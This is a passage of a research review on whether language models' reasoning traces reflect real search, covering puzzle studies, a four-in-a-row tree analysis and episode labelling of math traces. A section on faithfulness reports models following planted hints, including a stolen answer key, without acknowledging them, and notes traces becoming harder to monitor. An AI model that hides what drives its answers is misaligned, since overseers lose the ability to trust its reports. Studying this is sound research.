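Lu and colleagues also calculate how often a wandering solver would succeed. They imagine a tree with two branches at every decision. After d decisions, the tree has 2^d leaves, m of which are solutions. A complete depth-first search always finds a solution. The wandering solver sometimes overlooks a branch and everything beyond it. Let q be the probability that it keeps the branch it needs at any one decision.

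To reach a particular solution, the solver has to keep the right branch every time, which has probability q^(d−1). It misses that solution with probability 1 − q^(d−1). If it misses each solution independently of the others, it misses all m with probability (1 − q^(d−1))^m. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

The exponent implies that one of the d decisions carries no risk, but using d instead would change little.

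With q = 0.9 and m = 8, the solver succeeds about 98% of the time at depth 10 and 32% at depth 30. With only one solution, the figures are 39% and 5%. Having several solutions can make an unreliable solver look almost perfect on shallow problems.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because solutions often share their first steps. Suppose the eight solutions all lie below one node and differ only in the last three decisions. If the solver overlooks a branch before that node, it loses all eight. Its success rate therefore can't exceed its chance of reaching the node, which is 0.9⁶, or 53%, at depth 10 and 0.9²⁶, or 6%, at depth 30. In the Game of 24, several solutions may start with the same useful step, so the plateau at low depths could be much lower than the formula predicts. On the other hand, the formula assumes that the solver never returns to a branch it overlooked, whereas models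 often start again.

The comparison also assumes a budget of more than d × 2^d steps, which is about 10,000 at depth 10 but 32 billion at depth 30. No trace is nearly that long, so at depth 30 a solver that tried to cover the whole tree would also run out of steps. Only a solver with some idea of where to look would have a good chance of succeeding.

### Eight tasks and a required log

To look for wandering in practice, Lu and colleagues chose eight tasks with known solution procedures:

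- counting a letter in a string
- finding the largest number in a sliding window
- counting islands on a grid
- computing the edit distance between two strings
- clustering points
- factorizing a number
- listing the permutations of a list with repeated elements
- the Game of 24

Some of these puzzles involve no search in the classical sense. Someone counting the h's in a string reads from left to right and has no alternatives to choose from.

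The prompts require a log in a fixed notation. For the permutations of 1, 3, 1, the log records a check of the empty list, then of [1], [1,1] and [1,1,3], which is complete. It then records backtracking to [1,1] and [1], followed by a check of [1,3]. Because the log backtracks one level at a time, it avoids the problem with jumps, and a program can compare it with a correct log.

Lu and colleagues describe this notation as a way to control how models format their thinking, but their published prompts let the model think at any length and require the log only in the final answer. The model therefore writes a free-form trace and then a report on it, so an error in the report may not reflect an error in the search. In one Game of 24 example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried many expressions but listed only a few in its log.

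Requiring a log can also make the model search when it doesn't need to. In one problem, the list to be arranged consisted of 1s and a single 2. The model soon worked out that there was one arrangement for each position of the 2, which solves the problem without any search. It then wrote thousands of words about how a backtracking program would produce these arrangements, and kept going back to the empty list when it should have gone back one level. The model failed to simulate the program, but this is weak evidence of how it would have solved the problem if nobody had asked for a log.

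Lu and colleagues sort the errors they found into eight types.

| Failure | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | Explores states that don't exist | Counts up to position 94 in an 80-character string |
| Procedure omission | Leaves out part of the space | Takes 30 numbers to be 29 and skips the last window |
| Incorrect backtracking | Returns to the wrong state | Goes back to the empty list instead of one level |
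| State revisitation | Repeats something it has already tried | Calculates 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times |
| Infinite self-loop | Repeats the same few steps until it runs out of tokens | Goes through the same two expressions 90 times |
| State staleness | Uses an outdated state | Clusters points that already belong to another cluster |
| Execution error | Gets a calculation or lookup wrong | Makes a mistake in dividing a large number |
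| Unfaithful conclusion | Gives an answer that doesn't match the trace | Tries many expressions but reports only a few |

They call the last three "evaluation errors", but these are mistakes in tracking or reporting states, not in judging how promising a state is. None of the eight types covers a model that understands its options but picks a poor one. State revisitation, which is close to what ReJump's forgetting rate measures, can be harmless. For example, the model that kept arriving at 19 still found the solution, 8 × (13 − 12 + 2).

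The examples show that these failures occur, but not how often. To quantify them, Lu and colleagues used the permutation task to measure coverage, the share of all valid permutations that a model reached. They tested six models, from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to OpenAI's o3. Coverage fell for all six as the number of permutations grew, and it fell sooner for the smaller models.

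Coverage is a sensible measure here because the task is to list everything. But it combines all the failure types, and for any model with limited space it must eventually fall as the list gets longer. The three smaller models could write at most 32,768 tokens. If each permutation took 30 tokens to log, they would run out of tokens after about 1,100 permutations, even if they made no errors. The results for DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 each come from a single run.

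### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, applied a format to the trace itself. Their prompts told models to write out a complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution. They used four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- **Tower of Hanoi** with n discs, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping**, in which n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
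- **River Crossing**, in which n actors and their n agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Three pairs need 11 crossings.
- **Blocks World**, another name for Blocksworld.

A program searched each trace for text that looked like a list of moves, put the lists into a standard form and recorded where each one appeared. A simulator then played each list move by move, noted the first illegal move and checked whether the final position was the goal.

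The simulator's verdicts are exact, so the uncertainty is in what the program extracted. The program could miss an idea that the model never wrote as a list, and it dropped repeated lists, which removed evidence of revisits. Because the method analyzes whole solutions, it can show how many candidates a model generated and which were correct, but not which earlier state the model went back to, so a careful tree search and plain generate-and-test could look the same.

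Shojaee and colleagues analyzed the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this way. On easy puzzles, it often wrote a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it explored wrong solutions first and found correct ones late. On the hardest, it found no correct solution and often stayed with an early mistake. In the Tower of Hanoi, the first change came at about five discs and the second at about eight.

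Final-answer accuracy also fell to almost zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle, for all the reasoning models in the study, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Their traces grew longer with puzzle size up to roughly that point and then got shorter, although most were well below the length limit. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have a fundamental limit in how they scale their reasoning.

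The Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence about exploration, because a simple recursive procedure determines every move without any search. River Crossing with three pairs is more informative. Six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, allow at most 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, many of them unsafe. A model could go through all of them in a single trace. Yet the models mostly failed at this size, making their first illegal move as early as the fourth crossing. They seem to have had trouble applying the rules rather than exploring enough arrangements. In one trace for two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported a rule violation where there was none.

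### Objections and replies

*The Illusion of Thinking* drew several objections, and Shojaee and colleagues answered some of them in a revised version.

One objection is that the models had too little room to write their answers. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates that each move takes 10 tokens, corrected from 5 in an earlier version. At that rate, the solution for 12 discs takes about 41,000 tokens and the one for 13 takes about 82,000, over the 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed puzzles with more than 12 discs. But the solution for eight discs would take only about 2,600 tokens, and the models typically made their first error around move 40 or 50 out of 255. The output limit explains failures on the largest puzzles but not the collapse at eight discs.

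Another objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that a boat for three can't bring more than five pairs across under these rules, but the original study tested larger groups with such a boat. A model that tried everything and correctly reported that there was no solution would have scored zero, and it would also fail Lu and colleagues' effectiveness condition. Shojaee and colleagues now use only groups of up to five pairs, and reply that the models mostly fail with three or more.

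Critics also suggested that long answers give a model more chances to make a mistake, since models usually pick each token partly at random. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by having DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token. It solved no eight-disc puzzles this way, compared with 18.2% under normal sampling, so random choice was not the main cause of its failures.

However, errors can accumulate without random choice. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models for the first moves of a ten-disc puzzle and gave them a rule for which disc to move each time. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. They argue that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, add up until the model writes a wrong token. In their tests, this account fit the results much better than one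 in which every token has the same independent chance of being wrong.

They fitted two parameters separately for each model and task, so the good fit supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. Length alone also doesn't easily explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with 10 discs but failed before move 50 with 12. Still, the experiment shows that a model can fail at the Tower of Hanoi even when it has nothing to search for.

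Shojaee and colleagues had found something similar when they put solution algorithms in the prompts for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The models did no better, which the researchers took as a failure to carry out given steps. That interpretation is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, but the Checker Jumping algorithm tries every legal move and backtracks when it gets stuck. A model following it would still have to do the whole search, and might write far more than the solution itself.

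### Newer models

These results come from models released by mid-2025. In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues reported tests of six models on nine puzzles, each with several levels of difficulty (*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*). In the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth level. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level, but it succeeded at higher levels of Checker Jumping than the other models did, though all six failed at the highest levels. In River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro remained reliable at levels where the others often failed.

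The newer models had moved the point of collapse on some puzzles without removing it. The models' ranking also changed from puzzle to puzzle, which would be surprising if one general ability to explore systematically determined the results. However, Utsho and colleagues scored only final answers, so the results don't show how the models searched. Their validator for Checker Jumping also accepts jumps over a piece of the same color, which the rules forbid, so it may have passed some illegal solutions.

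*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested more recent models on a different task, whose depth the researchers could vary. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 out of 10 problems at depth 15, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6 out of 10. At depth 127, each solved 3 out of 100, so accuracy still collapsed with depth in strong 2026 models. Accuracy was far higher when a model could write and run code. In one test, it rose from 1% without tools to 88% (44 out of 50) with them. A model that writes a correct search program has chosen a systematic method, even if it can't carry out that method in its own text.

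### Whether coverage is a fair requirement

A solver has to cover the whole search space if the task is to list every solution or prove that none exists. Requiring coverage is odd when one solution is enough, because heuristic search is meant to leave most of the space unexplored, as the Logic Theorist did.

Human solvers would often fail the test too, because they keep few earlier states in mind. Reber and Kotovsky's participants wandered even in a puzzle with only 32 states. Such behavior counts as search in Newell and Simon's theory, so a model that wanders in Lu and colleagues' sense may still be searching in the classical sense.

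But a model's earlier attempts remain in its input, so repeating one is a more serious fault in a trace than in a protocol, unless the model is checking its work.

Random choice would be a more useful baseline than full coverage. The Game of 24 puzzle with 3, 11, 11 and 12 has 22 possible first steps. A solver that picked one at random 22 times, with no record of earlier picks, would try about 14 different ones on average. A model that tried 20 different first steps in 22 attempts would very likely be using its earlier attempts to avoid repeats. A model that tried only six might be repeating itself for no reason, or it might have good reason to prefer those six. An analyst would have to look at its evaluations to tell.

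## Four-in-a-row: does the written search tree decide the move?

A model can write out a search and reach its answer another way, as the maze models trained on swapped logs did. A board game is a good setting for testing whether this happens in ordinary reasoning traces, because every option is a move with coordinates and the model must choose one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, compared the moves models considered in their traces with the moves they made. They conclude that models write out lines of play several moves deep but choose as if they had looked only one move ahead.

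### The game and the written trees

In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns. The first to get four in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line wins. Players can use any empty cell, unlike in Connect Four, where pieces drop to the bottom. The game is much rarer online than chess, so a model is less likely to play it from memory.

Chen and colleagues held a tournament among 27 models in which every pair played four games. On each turn, the model received the board as a line of text, reasoned about it and gave the coordinates of its move. Complete traces were available for only 14 of the models, for a total of 9,696 traces.

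GPT-5 then turned each trace into a search tree. Suppose a model considers playing at (2,4), expects the opponent to answer at (1,3) or (2,2), and also mentions (0,3) as a possible move. The tree has two branches, one for (2,4) with two replies below it and one for (0,3) with nothing below it. The model's next move is at depth 1, the opponent's reply is at depth 2, and so on.

A program that only looks for coordinates can't draw these trees, because models also name cells when they describe the board. "White has a piece at (1,3)" describes the current state, while "if White plays (1,3)" applies an operator to it. A pattern-matching program found 18.1 coordinates per trace, but a human reader found 6.3 moves.

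To check GPT-5's work, a person drew the trees for 140 traces by hand. The average similarity was .956 on the measure that Zeng and colleagues used for ReJump, and 75% of the trees matched exactly. GPT-5's accuracy fell with depth, from 97.3% of moves found at depth 1 to 83.7% at depth 4. It added about as many wrong moves as it missed correct ones, so it did not make the trees look systematically shallower than they were. This test is more convincing than ReJump's because it used real traces rather than texts written to match a tree. But only one person drew trees, so the test doesn't measure how often two people would draw the same tree.

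The trees were shallow, with a maximum depth that averaged 1.78 moves across models and ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. In a typical trace, the model named several moves it could make and an opponent's reply to some of them.

Models with larger trees won more games. When Chen and colleagues separated breadth (the number of first moves a model considered) from depth, breadth predicted the win rate and depth added nothing to the prediction. But they had only 14 models, and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect of depth.

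They also ran one model, GPT-OSS-120B, at two levels of reasoning effort. It searched more and won more at the higher level, which they take as causal evidence that search improves play. The comparison shows that more reasoning helped this model, but the extra branches may not be the cause, because the higher setting may also have given it more room to read the board correctly.

### Four ways to choose a move from a tree

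The extracted trees contain moves but no evaluations. If a model writes that (2,4) looks strong, GPT-5 records the move and leaves out the judgment. Chen and colleagues therefore had to supply an evaluation, which they adapted from research on human players.

The function h gives each position a score. It counts useful patterns, such as two or three pieces in a line that the opponent hasn't blocked, and adds a bonus for pieces near the center. The opponent's patterns count against the model. Each type of pattern has a weight, and a factor C multiplies the patterns of whichever side is about to move. The researchers chose the weights and C separately for each language model, to make its actual moves as probable as possible.

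They then compared four rules for turning these scores into a choice. The full-tree rule uses value backup, which means calculating the value of a move from the positions that could follow it. It assumes that each side plays its best move, so it takes the highest value on the model's turns and the lowest on the opponent's. This is called minimax:

- V(s) = h(s) if the trace goes no further than position s.
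- V(s) = the highest value among the next positions in the tree if the model is to move.
- V(s) = the lowest value among them if the opponent is to move.

The myopic rule scores only the position right after each first move. The following made-up tree shows how the two rules can disagree.

| First move | Score right after the move | Scores after the opponent's replies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −3 or 5 |
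| B | 2 | 1 |

The myopic rule selects A, because 4 is more than 2. The full-tree rule selects B, which it values at 1, because the opponent's best reply to A would leave −3. If the trace also contained an answer to that reply that brought the score back up to 6, the reply would be worth 6. The opponent's best reply to A would then leave 5, and the full-tree rule would also select A.

The discount rule mixes the two. For a position with further moves below it in the tree,

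V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × (the best next value for the side to move)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 this is the myopic rule, and at γ = 1 it is the full-tree rule. In the original example, A is worth 4 − 7γ and B is worth 2 − γ, so the preferred move changes from A to B when γ passes 1/3.

The no-tree rule is a baseline that uses the myopic rule's scoring for every legal move, including those not in the trace.

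None of the rules always picks the move with the highest value. Each gives move i a probability of

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

where the sum covers all the moves the rule considers. In the example, the myopic rule gives A a probability of 88%, and the full-tree rule gives B 98%.

### The myopic rule fits better

Chen and colleagues fitted the rules to 13 language models, leaving out one with too few usable trees. The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all of them. On turns where only one of the two rules predicted the move, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted value of γ was close to zero for every model, so the discount rule gave almost no weight to deeper positions.

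The myopic rule also did better than the no-tree rule. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the trees carry information about the choice, but it is weak evidence because of how the trees were made. GPT-5 was given the final answer along with the trace and told to include the chosen move in the tree, and the researchers dropped any turn where that move was still missing. The myopic rule therefore selected from a short list that always contained the chosen move, while the no-tree rule selected from every empty cell.

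The myopic and full-tree rules worked from the same lists, so their comparison doesn't have this problem. To check that their method could distinguish the two rules, the researchers used the real trees to simulate players that followed each rule exactly. The method identified the correct rule for both kinds of player for 12 of the 13 models.

When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general way of scoring positions, the myopic rule again fit better for every model. But for some models, γ was no longer close to zero. It was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. They describe these values as small, but at 0.44 the deeper positions get nearly half the weight. For these models, the claim that deeper positions play no part depends on how the analyst scores the board.

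The rules could also make a player that looks ahead seem myopic, because some threats are visible before anyone carries them out. If the opponent has three pieces in a line with a free cell at the end, the function h already counts this against the model. A model might reject a move because its trace includes "then they win at (2,6)", and the myopic rule could predict the rejection without using that reply. The fitted C gave more weight to the opponent's threats for models that won more games.

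The other is that traces follow some moves further than others. If a trace gives a reply to A but none to B, the full-tree rule compares the position after the opponent's reply to A with the position immediately after B. This tends to make A look worse. If models examine most closely the moves they are inclined to make, the full-tree rule will underrate many of the moves they choose. The factor C depends on whose turn it is, so it can correct for part of this, but probably not all.

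The simulations don't test either possibility, because each simulated player followed one of the two rules exactly. They can't show what result the method would give for a player that used the deeper moves in some third way, for example only to rule out first moves that lose at once. The results are good evidence that these language models don't carry out minimax on the trees they write, but weaker evidence that the deeper moves have no influence.

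### Removing parts of the trace

Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether the trace influences the move, using three of the models. They deleted paragraphs from a finished trace, gave the edited trace back to the model and had it choose a move again. The model had to answer in at most 64 new tokens, without resuming its reasoning.

Claude Opus 4.7 first labeled every paragraph by whether it described the board, analyzed a particular first move, compared several moves or announced the final decision. It also recorded which future moves each paragraph mentioned and at what depth. On 150 paragraphs that a person also labeled, Claude found 98.2% of the moves the person had marked in the analysis paragraphs and gave 97.2% of those the same depth as the person did.

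When the researchers removed only the last paragraph, which states the decision, each model changed its move on at most 2.1% of turns, so the models were not simply copying that paragraph. The researchers then removed more of the text as well, and the table gives the share of turns on which each of the three models changed its move.

| What the researchers removed | Branch of the chosen move | Largest branch of a rejected move |
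|---|---|---|
| The whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Everything except paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, but with paragraphs that mention only opponent replies put back | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The trace affects the choice, since deleting the analysis of the chosen move often led the model to pick a different one. Shallow paragraphs alone restored the original choice on at least 95% of turns, and the paragraphs about replies had almost no further effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallowest evaluation of each move drives the decision.

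The three models still made the same move on 68.0%, 61.2% and 39.8% of turns after the whole branch was deleted. Some of these moves may have been obvious from the board, or from the opening paragraphs about threats, which the researchers left in place. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes a trace that is sufficient for an answer, because it alone could determine the answer, from one that is necessary, because the model doesn't get the answer directly from the prompt. On these turns, the deleted branch was not necessary for the final choice.

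### What the shallow paragraphs may contain

The strongest reason to doubt the conclusion about depth is that a shallow paragraph can report the result of a deep analysis. Suppose a model spends three paragraphs working through the replies to (1,4) and then writes, "So (1,4) is the strongest move." That sentence would count as shallow because it mentions only a first move. If the experiment puts it back without the reasoning behind it, the model can still choose (1,4). The experiment would then show no effect from the deeper paragraphs, even though they might have determined that sentence.

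The restored paragraphs also name the chosen move again, so some of the recovery could come from the mention itself rather than from any evaluation. Restoring only a neutral sentence, such as "I could also play (1,4)", would show how much the mention contributes.

A better test of the deeper analysis would interrupt the model before it states its conclusion. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method on mathematics problems, restarting the model many times before and after each step. In four-in-a-row, a researcher could stop the trace after the replies to (1,4), delete them, and let the model continue reasoning. If it then judged (1,4) differently, the replies had influenced its judgment.

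Changing the replies would be even more informative than deleting them, because a false statement gives the model a reason to do something else, while deletion only removes reasons. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) draws this distinction and inserts errors into traces to see whether they constrain what the model writes next. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) goes further by designing each change to point to a known alternative answer. A researcher could alter one deep line so that the opponent wins after (1,4) but not after (0,3), then check whether the model switches to (0,3). A switch to (0,3) would be much better evidence than a switch to any other move.

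The third row of the table is also a limited test of depth. The researchers put back only paragraphs that mention opponent replies and no other moves. They left out paragraphs like "if I play (1,4), they block at (1,5), and then I take (2,4)", which mentions moves at three depths. Much of the lookahead probably has this form. Restoring the shallow paragraphs had also already reduced the change rate to below 5%, so restoring others could not lower it much further.

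The model could in principle redo some of the deleted work without writing it down, a problem that *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) raises for removal experiments in general. The 64-token limit prevented the models from rewriting the analysis, but not from detecting in one step that a cell needed blocking. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* examined the internal states of language models and found that they also plan only a short way ahead internally, so they are unlikely to reconstruct long lines of play this way. But the traces contain few long lines to reconstruct. In the 140 hand-coded traces, about 70% of the moves were at depth 1.

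Even if models disregard their deeper analysis, this may be sensible. A model has to keep track of the board in text, so its account of the position may get less reliable with every imagined move. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to give distant positions little weight for this reason. A program could check the model's descriptions by playing out each written line and comparing them with the real board. If the descriptions were often wrong at depth 3, ignoring them would be reasonable.

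The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that, in the last stage of the decision, these models can choose a move using shallow statements alone. It does not show whether deeper analysis helped to produce those statements. Both the fits and the deletions come from a single game, in which an open threat is easy to see. Deeper lines might matter more in a game where good moves look bad at first.

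### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues contrast the language models with human players of the same game, who look four to six moves ahead. That estimate comes from van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. They fitted a heuristic search program to each person's moves, rather than recording people thinking aloud, and measured the length of the best line in the program's tree. The program predicted 40.8% of the moves of 40 players, well above chance, and its searches also helped to predict response times and where people looked.

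Van Opheusden and colleagues warn against taking the estimated depth too literally. It is higher than players' reports and earlier studies suggest, and the later moves in the program's plan are only loosely specified. The program also tends to keep searching after its decision has settled. When the researchers gave it a rule for stopping earlier, the estimated depth fell.

A depth of 1.78 in a written trace and a depth of four to six in a fitted program are different quantities. A model may leave some of the moves it considers out of its trace, and the program may search further than the person did. The tests of the myopic rule also differed. In the human study, the fitting process could choose the tree that best explained a person's moves, but the full-tree rule for language models was limited to the tree in the trace. Recording people thinking aloud as they play and coding the transcripts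 the same way as the traces would give a fairer comparison, although people also leave out moves.

Chen and colleagues also say that human expertise comes mainly from deeper search. In the study they cite, 30 people improved over five sessions by about 90 points on the Elo scale, a standard rating of playing strength. In the fitted program, deeper planning accounted for 36 of these points and overlooking fewer patterns on the board accounted for 46. In another experiment, people planned deeper when they had more time per move, but they did not play better.

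Beginners may resemble the language models more closely. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* describes people new to a game as simulating it without much depth, and represents experienced four-in-a-row players with a search of about five moves. Chen and colleagues see a mismatch between the models' expert-like writing and their beginner-like decisions. Comparing the writing to an expert's seems too generous, since most of the extracted trees were shallow.

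### Do traces disclose what drives an answer?

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. A trace would be less faithful if the model did not use what it had written, which was the question in four-in-a-row, or if the trace omitted something the model did use.

Researchers usually test for omissions by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favored that answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorized access to the answer key. If the model switched to the suggested answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it and checked whether the trace acknowledged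 this.

This happened 10,276 times. By the main measure, models acknowledged the hint in their traces in 69.7% of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge hints than smaller ones. The type of hint made a large difference. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, but the answer they had supposedly given earlier in only 35.5%.

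These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. For the main measure, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace's reasoning depended on the hint. Young also used a second procedure, which counted a trace as acknowledging the hint if it contained certain phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believed, and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three other models. This procedure gave an overall acknowledgment rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% under the main measure and 97.3% under the second procedure. Many traces apparently mentioned the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer.

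*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a related objection, arguing that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. A trace can also name a hint that had no effect on the reasoning, so a keyword search can produce both false negatives and false positives.

Young also reports results from a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this pattern is common, a trace is most likely to leave out an influence when it leads to the right answer, which is also when a reader has the least reason to look for one.

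Sometimes the model's internal state reveals the influence before the model has written anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiments with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. In predicting whether the model would use a hint, probes applied before the first word of the trace were as accurate as another language model that read the whole trace. Probes applied after the trace were more accurate than that other model.

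An undisclosed hint mainly affects the selection part of a claim about search. A trace might lay out four options and give a reason for choosing the third, when the model chose it because of a remark in the prompt. The states, operators and candidates could all be real, but the search tree would still misrepresent why the model chose that option. Hint experiments can't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because they plant a strong influence and examine only the cases where it worked.

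### When only a summary is available

All of these methods require the complete trace. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, show users only a summary of it. Chen and colleagues therefore could not analyze 13 of the 27 models in their tournament, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their findings about search apply to the models whose full traces were available, most of which date from 2025.

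A summary can make a search look tidier than it was. If it leaves out a branch that the model abandoned, a reader can't tell whether the model ever considered that branch. It can also leave out returns to earlier states. Outside researchers also can't delete a paragraph from the original trace and run the model again.

Young's results give some idea of how much a shorter account can omit. A keyword count found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the full traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Final answers are not summaries of the trace, so a good summary might preserve more.

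Complete traces may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

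## Mathematics problems: labelling a trace by episodes

Most mathematics problems, unlike the Game of 24 and four-in-a-row, have no rules that determine what counts as a move. Someone who has to prove an inequality can rewrite it, try small numbers or look for a known theorem, and nobody could list all the options in advance. One way to analyze a trace on such a problem is to label each part of the text by its function, such as planning or checking, instead of identifying states and operators.

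### Schoenfeld's recordings

For *Mathematical Problem Solving* (1985), the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld recorded hundreds of hours of students and mathematicians thinking aloud as they worked on problems for which they had no ready method. He divided each session into episodes, which are stretches of work with a single function and could last several minutes.

His original scheme had six types of episode: reading the problem, analyzing it, exploring possible approaches, planning, implementing the plan and verifying the result. Researchers later added a seventh, monitor, for remarks in which solvers assess their own work.

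In one session, two students had to find the largest triangle that fits inside a circle. They guessed that it was equilateral and spent the rest of the session, about 20 minutes, trying to calculate its area. When Schoenfeld asked how the area would help them, they couldn't tell him. They knew enough geometry to make progress, but they never considered whether the calculation was worth doing.

In a 1992 review, *Learning to Think Mathematically*, Schoenfeld reported that in about 60% of attempts, students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck to it whatever happened. After his course on problem solving, the figure was below 20%. By contrast, a mathematician working on an unfamiliar geometry problem spent more than half of his time making sense of it, and kept commenting on how the work was going. Schoenfeld concluded that success depends on control as well as knowledge. Solvers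 have to choose what to pursue, notice when it isn't working and drop it. In classical search terms, these are selection, evaluation and backtracking.

### From minutes to sentences

*Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the seven labels to DeepSeek-R1's responses to 38 mathematics problems from the SAT, an American college admission test. Human annotators gave each of 915 paragraphs one of three broad labels (general work, exploring or verifying), then gave each of 3,087 sentences one of the seven specific labels. The study used two levels because a model may, for example, plan how to check an answer, which is planning within verification.

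Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, dropped the paragraph-level labels and worked on a much larger scale. They collected 410,991 sentences from the responses of 15 models to 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Their method, ThinkARM, adds an eighth label for sentences that state an answer. GPT-5 labelled every sentence, with a code book and the preceding text as context, and had to justify each label.

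The following made-up trace shows how the code book works. The problem is to count the integers n from 1 to 100 for which n² + n is divisible by 6.

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. "We need to count the n from 1 to 100 for which 6 divides n² + n." | Read |
| 2. "n² + n is n(n + 1), and one of two consecutive integers is always even." | Analyze |
| 3. "So now we need to find out when 3 divides n(n + 1)." | Analyze or plan |
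| 4. "Maybe small cases will show a pattern." | Explore |
| 5. "n = 1 gives 2, n = 2 gives 6, n = 3 gives 12 and n = 4 gives 20." | Implement |
| 6. "Wait." | Monitor |
| 7. "3 fails to divide the product only if n leaves remainder 1." | Analyze |
| 8. "There are 34 such n up to 100, and 100 − 34 = 66." | Implement |
| 9. "Let me check: from 1 to 6, it works for 2, 3, 5 and 6, about the same share." | Verify |
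| 10. "The answer is 66." | Answer |

Sentence 3 fits two labels. It is analysis because it draws a conclusion from sentence 2, and a plan because it states the next step. The code book lists "therefore" as a sign of analysis and "we need to" as a sign of planning, so the wording doesn't decide between them. An annotator has to pick one, and the choice affects any count of how often models plan.

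Sentences 4 and 5 are part of the same attempt but get different labels. The code book uses "explore" only for the tentative suggestion and labels the calculation that follows as implementation. Schoenfeld could have treated both as one episode of exploration. A high share of "explore" sentences therefore shows that a model writes many tentative suggestions, but doesn't show how much work goes into trying them.

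The meaning of "monitor" has changed even more. In ThinkARM it covers short remarks with almost no content, such as "Wait" or "Hmm". Schoenfeld listened for comments that an approach was taking too long. In ThinkARM, such a comment would probably count as verification, because that label covers judgments about whether a method is effective. It also covers checking a final answer, so it combines evaluation with the goal test.

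### How well coders agree

To test GPT-5's labels, people coded the responses to nine of the 100 problems, about 7,000 sentences. GPT-5 chose the same label as they did 86.3% of the time. Some agreement would occur by luck, especially when a few labels are very common, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.83, which implies a chance agreement of about 20%. The published table of matches and mismatches implies that GPT-5 recognized 95% of the sentences that people had labelled "implement" and 91% of those labelled "explore", but only 73% for "analyze" and 72% for "monitor". Its most common error was labelling "analyze" sentences as "implement".

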